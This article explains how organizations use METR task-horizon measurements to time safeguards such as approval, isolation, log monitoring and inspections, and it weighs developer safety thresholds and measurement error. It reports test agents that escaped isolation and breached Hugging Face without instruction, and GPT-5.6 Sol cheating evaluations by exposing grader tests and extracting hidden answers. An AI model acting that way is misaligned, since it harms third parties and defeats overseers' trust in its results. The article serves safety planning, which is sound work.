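# Using task-horizon trends to time deployment safeguards inside organizations

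## What a task horizon is and why organizations use it to plan safeguards

A task horizon measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. It has a 50% horizon of two hours if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which found that the horizon of the best models had grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Some organizations now use that trend to estimate when they will need a given safeguard.

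A safeguard is a measure that reduces harm from a deployed AI system, such as human approval of an agent's actions, activity logging, access limits, or protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. An organization can need months to design, install and test one, and new models come out faster than that. METR's web page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gained ten models between November 2025 and May 2026, and METR listed three more that it had not yet measured. According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the measured 50% horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. If a team had begun a four-month safeguard project the day Opus 4.5 came out, agents on the market would have had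 more than twice the horizon it had planned for by the time it finished. To decide when to begin, planners therefore need some idea of what models will be able to do when the safeguard is ready.

Frontier AI companies have published frontier safety policies, which are rules that tie levels of ability to required safeguards. Each of these levels is called a capability threshold, and the matching safeguard has to be in place when a model reaches it. Kwa and colleagues cite these commitments as one reason good capability measures matter. An organization that only deploys other companies' models can set its own thresholds in the same way. The lead time is the time between now and the estimated crossing of a threshold, and the build time is how long the organization needs to get the safeguard working. If the build time is longer than the lead time, the work is already late.

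### How METR computes a horizon

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. New benchmarks start out hard, but a few years later the best models solve nearly every problem. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it no longer tells the best models apart. The next benchmark has its own scale, which makes it difficult to compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025. David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, said in the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that the project aimed for a single vertical axis covering the whole period. Human working time can serve as that axis because it applies equally to a three-second question and an eight-hour project. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with the proposal to describe AI abilities by human time, and point to similar concepts in earlier work by Joseph Carlsmith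 and Ajeya Cotra.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete tasks as quickly as they can. One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Working out the rules that turn one data format into another, and writing a script to apply them, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics processor, takes about 8 hours.

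These timings are the human baseline. METR uses only successful attempts, and where several people succeeded, it takes the geometric mean so that one very slow worker doesn't dominate the result. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The original paper used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timing.

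Next, the agent attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR currently describes using six. Each run counts as a pass or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Staff also check for runs that the agent passed by cheating, and rescore them. Evaluating one model usually takes at least one to two weeks.

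The last step is to fit a curve. At the time of the first release, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), current models succeeded almost always on tasks that take people under 4 minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about 4 hours. METR draws an S-shaped (logistic) curve through results like these, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula as

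$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where *p* is the predicted chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. The fit finds the other two numbers, *h* and *β*, separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For any other success rate *p*, the horizon is

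$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which for 80% comes to *h* multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β).

For example, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR results that the forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. These two horizons give a slope of about 0.815. With that slope, the first formula gives GPT-5 a predicted success rate of 89% on a ten-minute task, 66% on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. The gap between its two horizons is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which is a large difference when deciding how closely to supervise an agent.

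Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast, gave Rein an example suggesting that human time may not be a fair stand-in for difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for someone who knows how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure and get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires, though he called this an open area. The reasoning is that agents already know a great deal and fail more often at stringing many steps together than at any single step. Data from the first suite give this fair support, since the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in how often models succeeded, but length still leaves a good deal unexplained.

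### The three task suites

A horizon only has meaning relative to a task suite, the set of tasks on which METR measures it. The suite in the original paper, Time Horizon 1, had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks between one minute and 30 hours long, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems in machine learning. The other 66 were single-step tasks of 30 seconds or less, which METR wrote so that it could place very old models such as GPT-2 on the scale at all. (GPT-2's horizon came out at two seconds.)

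In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. Anyone who uses a horizon in a plan should therefore record which task suite produced it.

In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and by May the measurements page carried a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, introduced a third suite, Time Horizon 2, on November 20. The new suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),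 which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

### What the number does not mean

A task horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, though it is most often misread as the length of time an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. An agent may also run for a week doing only short tasks. METR gives the example of a batch of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times because a thousand people could split it up and work in parallel. A safety rule that caps an agent's unattended running time at its task horizon would therefore confuse the time people need for a task with the time the agent runs.

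An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks whose length is near its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A planner therefore can't assume that a 50% success rate would stop half of all harmful attempts, because the harmful task may be one the agent always solves, in which case its failures on other tasks offer no protection.

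The tasks are also a narrow sample of intellectual work. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, partly because METR's main worries about catastrophic risk involve those fields and partly because a computer can check the answers. In a January note on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) reported similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. METR also estimated in the note that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even the newest models do poorly on tasks that call for judgment. For the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

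An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can automate an eight-hour job. METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, so its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer than for someone who has that background. Every task is also self-contained and has a clear pass mark, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Even within software, METR cautions against handing over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more. The current task suites are too small to measure a horizon at 99% success, which would take roughly 300 very different tasks at each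 length.

### Why the trend appeals to planners

Despite its many qualifications, the task horizon appeals to planners because it has grown at a fairly steady rate. Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date, and the points fell close to a straight line, which means that the horizon doubled at roughly regular intervals. They estimated this doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. Estimates from recent models alone are shorter.

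If task horizons double at a fixed interval, planners can convert a capability gap into months. Suppose an organization has decided that it needs a new approval system before agents reach a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and the best model it can buy has a horizon of two hours. The horizon must double three times to reach 16 hours, which would take 21 months at seven months per doubling or 12 months at four. The organization can compare either figure with the time needed to build the system to see whether work has to start now. Percentage scores on ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this calculation because they stop at 100.

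METR argued that, because the trend is so steep, even a tenfold error in its horizons would shift the predicted arrival of a given ability by only about two years. The arithmetic is right, since a factor of ten is a little over three doublings. Two years is a small error for someone asking whether month-long tasks are five years away or fifty, but a much larger one for an organization with a safeguard that takes six months to build.

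The trend already informs safety judgments. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR noted that this was in line with the trend, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5 with respect to automated AI research and agents that copy themselves beyond human control. The horizon was one of several pieces of evidence METR considered, along with whether OpenAI had changed the model's design or training in ways that would affect the risk.

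Doublings of the task horizon can represent different amounts of progress, even if past data fall on a straight line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs; outside that range, the usual relationship roughly held. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A planner who counts doublings assumes they will keep arriving at a steady pace, which the definition of the horizon does not guarantee.

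## Choosing the capability that makes a safeguard necessary

Counting doublings helps a planner only if there is a threshold to count toward. To set one, the planner can pick one safeguard and ask what an agent would have to be able to do before going without it became unacceptable. For example, a firm might require a person to approve every change to its live systems. This rule adds little while the agent only suggests code that a developer reads and pastes in. Once the agent can write, test and release a change by itself, a bad change can reach customers before anyone has seen it unless the rule is in place.

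Safeguards cost money and slow people down, which is a reason to add each one only when a capability makes it necessary. OpenAI's newest monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A threshold marks the point where a safeguard becomes worth that kind of burden. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), that point depends on the safeguards a model already has, so two organizations with the same agent can reasonably choose different thresholds.

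### Three ways longer tasks can create the need

An agent that can finish long tasks may be able to carry out a harmful project from start to finish. Breaking into a company's network, for example, means finding a way in, stealing passwords, moving between machines and copying data out. If the agent can only manage an hour of this work at a time, someone with the right skills still has to plan the attack and connect the steps. An agent whose horizon covers the whole project removes the need for that person. The fitting safeguard is to limit the agent's access by isolating it from other systems and giving it only the passwords and permissions its current job requires. Task length is a fairly direct measure of when this safeguard is needed, since a planner can estimate how long the project would take a skilled person and compare that with the agent's horizon.

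If an attempt at a harmful project can be repeated, the 50% horizon is the wrong one to compare with the project's length. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. With GPT-5's slope of 0.815, its 10% horizon would be about 15 times its 50% horizon, or roughly 34 hours instead of 2 hours 17 minutes. The 34-hour figure is rough because it lies beyond the length of METR's tasks. Real attempts also aren't independent, since an agent fails some tasks every time. Even so, a planner who waits for the 50% horizon to reach the project's length will probably add the safeguard too late.

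Agents can also produce more work than people can review. Suppose that checking work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. Ten agents that each complete 20 hours' worth of human work a day would then create 20 hours of checking, but two reviewers with six free hours each could cover only 12. One suitable safeguard is to analyze activity logs automatically and have people review whatever is flagged. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to a similar approach for its own AI development, collecting logs of all critical development activity and having AI search them for security threats and for concerning behavior by staff or models.

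An agent's task horizon is only an indirect measure of the review load. A longer horizon lets an organization delegate more, and it makes each piece of work bigger and harder to check. But the load also depends on how many agents are running and how fast they work. Agents with a one-hour horizon could attempt a thousand one-hour problems, and checking the results would overwhelm most reviewers. An organization can instead measure the load directly by comparing the hours needed to check its agents' work each week with the hours its reviewers have.

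The remaining danger is that mistakes accumulate before anyone checks the work. Suppose an agent has a two-hour 50% horizon and fails at a constant rate, so it has an even chance of failing in each stretch of work that would take a person two hours. If staff inspect the results after eight hours' worth of such work, the chance of at least one failure is 94%. If the horizon doubles to four hours and staff, who now trust the agent more, wait until 16 hours' worth is done, the chance is still 94%, but twice as much later work may depend on the mistake. Scheduled inspections, with restore points that let staff return a project to an earlier state, are a good safeguard against this.

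The need for a safeguard depends only partly on task length. It also depends on how much work passes between inspections, which the organization decides, and on how easily staff can undo that work. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a single overnight run may contain several days of human work. A planner should therefore measure the time between inspections by the hours of human work it contains.

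### Needs that task length misses

Some safeguards become necessary because of what a model tends to do. During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in 2026, agents running with reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The breaches took considerable skill, but an equally skilled model that kept to its instructions would have done no damage. A horizon test scores whether an agent completes the task, so two models with the same horizon can differ widely in how often they overstep their instructions.

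Access rights matter just as much. A person can delete a customer database in a few seconds, so an agent with a one-minute horizon can do it too if it has permission. One of Anthropic's current thresholds includes access as a criterion. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and it requires only moderate ability to act autonomously and deceive. An organization could cross a threshold like this when its IT department grants new permissions, even if no new model has come out, and a horizon forecast would not predict that.

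Specialist knowledge is a third case, and biology is the clearest example. Anthropic's policy has one threshold for AI that significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Another is for AI that can substitute for the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whose expertise a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. A horizon compares the agent with someone who already has the skills, but these thresholds concern people who lack them and might never finish the task. A better test is an uplift trial, which compares how well novices do with and without the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

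### Measuring the horizon in the relevant field

Where task length matters, a planner should measure horizons on tasks from the field where the harm would occur. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times longer for software tasks than for operating a computer by its screen, a gap of five to seven doublings. If horizons double every four months, a firm that used the software figure to plan for a screen-operating agent would expect the danger about two years too early.

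The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a separate trend for hacking. Its tasks ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. Human experts have timed over a third of the tasks and estimated times for the rest. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, so that results stay comparable over time. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the latest published trend, a February 2026 estimate that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months.

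Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. At 4.7 months per doubling, growth from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 23 months. Yet Mythos Preview, tested about eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. With only six such tasks, the longest taking an expert 12 hours, AISI could not tell how much more the model could do or whether a faster trend had begun. The token limit also holds scores down, and without it models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

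AISI's cyber ranges are more useful for judging whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. These are simulated company networks in which the model starts with a foothold and has to complete the rest of the attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times. Nobody was defending these networks, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

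The evidence has since grown stronger. In December 2026 two models solved AISI's hardest range, which had no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by advising organizations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, NCSC says AI progress changes the risk calculation "for all organisations". A firm that plans to isolate its agents once models can complete a network attack doesn't need a forecast, because the best models already can.

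AISI's estimate that cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's results for 80% horizons in software over about the same period. A planner in a field with no measurements might therefore use the software growth rate as a first guess, but should not assume the same horizon.

### How developers word their thresholds

Most developers describe their thresholds in words. METR's comparison found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published frontier safety policies, and only those of xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores. But Anthropic once set a threshold in hours of human work, and that threshold is unusually easy to place on a task-horizon scale.

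Anthropic set a checkpoint for when a model could handle, on its own, "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". The checkpoint served as an early warning for the more serious ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, a security standard designed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic would also begin testing for the more serious ability.

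Even this wording leaves the timing very uncertain, because it gives no success rate. Since 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a model would reach the checkpoint at 80% success two to two and a half doublings later than at 50%. The delay would be 14 to 18 months if horizons double every seven months, or 8 to 10 months if they double every four. The checkpoint's range of two to eight hours adds another two doublings of uncertainty. An organization that borrows the idea should state one task length, one success rate and one task suite.

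Once models had passed the checkpoint, Anthropic had no similarly simple measure for the next level. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that this judgment relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it rewrote the policy. The current version has no checkpoint measured in hours, though Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

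A model now crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the earlier pace. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 81-fold.

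A planner can express this second condition as a doubling time, but not as a task length. If the horizon normally doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to early 2025, twice the pace means a doubling every 3.5 months. AISI's figure of 4.2 months for software since late 2024 is already close to that. But if 4.2 months is the normal pace, the threshold moves to 2.1 months. Anthropic requires the new rate to be double both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI. The threshold therefore depends on how much of the recent acceleration came from AI, which a planner can't determine from horizon data alone.

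Anthropic has needed several attempts to define this condition. In April 2026 it explained that the condition refers to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, which could double without doubling the pace. In July it added that the threshold would not apply if AI were only keeping progress steady while other sources of growth slowed. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy's change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

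The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each type of risk. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. For AI self-improvement, a model is High if its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it.

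Neither level is defined by a task length. A long horizon in AI research would be evidence that a model was approaching the High level, but an engineer also chooses problems, works with colleagues and deals with unclear goals, and horizon tasks mostly leave these out. The fivefold speed-up resembles Anthropic's doubling of pace, and it is similarly difficult to choose a baseline for it.

Google DeepMind's equivalent thresholds are its critical capability levels, at which a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if the company takes no countermeasures. According to version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by METR, DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. It has levels for misuse, for machine learning research and for misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers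 did not intend. The first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depends on how much expected harm a model adds by helping people with low to medium resources, which nobody can convert into hours. DeepMind's method can still produce a horizon threshold where the route to harm consists of long technical tasks, as in a network attack.

### Can anyone measure OpenAI's threshold?

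Critics object that OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement cannot be measured in practice. The framework does not define a generation of models precisely enough to show when two advances are equivalent, and "several months" could mean three or nine. It also includes no test for a superhuman research scientist. Measurements of progress are imprecise too. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of how long training algorithms take to double in efficiency ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months. A fivefold speed-up would exceed that threefold range, but would be hard to confirm from a few releases over a few months.

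Such an indicator can confirm that a safeguard was needed, but it also comes too late for developers to build one in time. If progress ran at five times its old pace for six months, developers would make two and a half years' worth of progress before the condition was met.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold caused similar confusion in July 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, experts disagreed about whether the model had reached the Critical level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if it had not, OpenAI should explain how the threshold works, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). OpenAI later placed a different model, Astra, at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* states that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding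 each step". Outsiders can at least test for that ability, though the description still gives no task length.

A more recent OpenAI proposal for shared limits on AI development comes closest to a reply on measurement. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI would judge when a model reaches a limit using perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, alongside other tests. This would help measure the pace of progress but would not show whether a model can do a scientist's job, and OpenAI has not specified the limits.

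Other developers defend qualitative thresholds in principle. Microsoft values their flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young, and Anthropic has argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or trigger too early. This defense is reasonable for a developer that can examine a finished model at length, but it is less useful to someone trying to predict a year ahead when a model will reach a threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers for measurable risk levels.

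Some critics would instead halt development when METR's 50% horizon reaches two months, about the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading machine learning conference. That threshold is clear, but two months is more than 300 working hours, and Time Horizon 1.1 was unreliable above 16 hours. Measuring such a long horizon would also require many very long tasks that resemble real research, which are expensive to create and to time.

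### Thresholds for a firm that buys its agents

A firm that only buys agents can avoid much of this difficulty. It does not have to decide when AI research has been automated, and it must leave weight protection and most biological testing to the developer. It controls what its agents can access, how much work they do and when people review the results, so it can tie its safeguards to things its own staff can observe.

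| Safeguard | Observable ability that calls for it | Does a task horizon help to date the need? |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of irreversible actions | With its current permissions, the agent can make payments, delete records or publish material | No. A task of a few seconds can do the damage |
| Isolation and narrowly limited permissions | A model at least as capable as the firm's agent would be can complete a simulated network attack in public tests | Yes, if it comes from cyber tasks |
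| Automated analysis of activity logs | The agents complete more work each week than reviewers have time to check | Partly. The number of agents and their speed also matter |
| Scheduled inspections with restore points | In trials, the agent continues past the usual inspection point and builds on its own unchecked work | Partly. The time between inspections and the ease of undoing work also matter |

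## How far to trust a single horizon measurement

When a task horizon helps to date a safeguard, the planner starts from a published estimate for the best current model. For recent models, that estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A planner who counts progress in doublings should count this error the same way. A factor of two is one doubling, a factor of 1.4 is half a doubling, and a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. If the published horizon is twice the true value, the model is one doubling further from the threshold than it appears, and the calculated lead time is too short by one doubling time.

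### What the confidence interval covers

METR gives a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. To calculate it, METR repeatedly draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random from its suite, then tasks from those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The interval is the range that contains 95% of the results, so it shows how much the horizon might change with a different selection of tasks. In its March note, METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two (one doubling) in each direction, because only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to 30 hours.

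METR's change of task suite in January 2026 shows that errors of this size occur. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, or 0.6 doublings, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The larger drop, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, is 1.2 doublings, even though the model had not changed. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but found that this explained only a small part of the differences.

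A few tasks can also change a result substantially. When METR excluded the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven, a difference of 0.7 doublings. Most of the drop came from excluding four machine learning problems in RE-Bench, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop is due to the small number of tasks.

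Developers could raise a model's measured horizon without meaning to. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the 2025 suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most that year, and their topics were public. A developer that trained heavily on those topics would get a longer horizon without a matching improvement elsewhere. One reader replied that the exponential trend also appears in other datasets, which is good support for the trend but doesn't make any single measurement more reliable.

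The confidence interval leaves out several other errors. METR calculates it by assuming that the human times are exact, that its scoring of cheating is correct and that the curve has the right shape.

### Human times for the longest tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 have estimated times. In the first suite, six of 14 long tasks had measured times, so METR's additions gave the suite more long tasks but made their timings less certain overall.

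METR checked the accuracy of its task lengths by comparing several people's times for the same task, and by comparing estimates with later measurements. About 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four, or two doublings. Some entries look plainly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data list the easy version of one of the contributor's tasks at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

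Random errors in the human task times partly cancel out over many tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and found that it widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. An error in the same direction on every task is more serious. If METR's testers were all slower than typical skilled workers by as much as one person usually differs from another, horizons would be too high by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, and if they were all faster by that much, horizons would be too low by the same factor. Such an error affects all models alike, so it barely changes the estimated growth rate, but it changes how close today's best model appears to be to a fixed threshold.

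METR also lowers its measured horizons by timing only successful human attempts. People who gave up or got a task wrong would presumably have needed longer to finish it, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, or 0.4 to 0.6 doublings.

A correction that METR tried has the opposite effect and lowers the horizon. The highest values in a set of uncertain time estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, and a strong model's 50% horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. METR added noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this suggested a 50% horizon 25–40% lower, or 0.4 to 0.7 doublings. METR is very unsure of the result and could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Because the two corrections are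 similar in size and opposite in direction, neither is a good reason to adjust a published horizon.

When a model's horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 is eight hours or more, at most five tasks near that horizon have measured human times. A reader can count these tasks for a given model in the data METR publishes behind its chart.

### When a model solves nearly everything

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. For strong models, it has very few longer tasks, as none in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12, and does not take the estimate literally. The interval spans 3.6 doublings and extends further above the estimate (2.5 doublings) than below it (1.2),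 because METR had many tasks that the model could solve and few that it couldn't. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it reflects the assumed shape of the curve rather than results at that length.

A suite with more long tasks gives a more precise measurement. On the first suite, Opus 4.5's interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, or 3.5 doublings. Time Horizon 1.1 has about twice as many long tasks, and on that suite the interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or 2.1 doublings.

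Small choices in the analysis also matter more when a model is near the end of the suite. On March 3, METR corrected its fitting method, which had mistakenly penalized steep curves and so made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is the corrected one, so METR's original figure was at most about 15 hours. A planner who copied the original figure in February would have had an outdated number within two weeks.

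By May, METR could give little more than a lower bound. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours the same day it added the model to its chart.

A lower bound is enough for some decisions. If a firm requires a safeguard at a 50% horizon of eight hours, a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours has passed the threshold. If the threshold is 40 hours, the same model could be up to 1.3 doublings short of it or already past it.

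Time Horizon 2 has much longer tasks, which should delay this problem, but the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update describes model capabilities as "getting harder to measure". A model's absence from the chart is also not evidence that it is weaker than the models shown, because METR measures only some releases and publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate.

### Runs in which the agent cheated

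GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, has three published horizons that differ only in how METR scored cheating. METR caught the agent cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some tasks, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would grade it with. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reported these results:

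| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The lowest and highest estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart. All three ways of counting cheating runs have drawbacks. Counting a cheating run as a failure is too harsh if the agent could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success is too generous, because finding a leaked answer is a different skill from doing the work. Excluding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the resulting interval covers almost ten doublings.

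METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to assess one model, but it means that Sol can't also count as fresh evidence for the trend. (OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, though METR writes that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.)

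How often an agent cheats also depends on the prompts and the wording of the tasks, so another tester might get a different horizon from the same model. A planner should find the evaluation report behind a new horizon estimate and check how the tester scored cheating. If the report gives only one estimate and doesn't mention cheating, the planner can't tell how much cheating affected it.

### The shape of the curve

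METR's formula describes each agent with only two numbers, so results on easy tasks can change the estimate for hard ones. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. A few of these failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. METR tested the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine (0.4 doublings) and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

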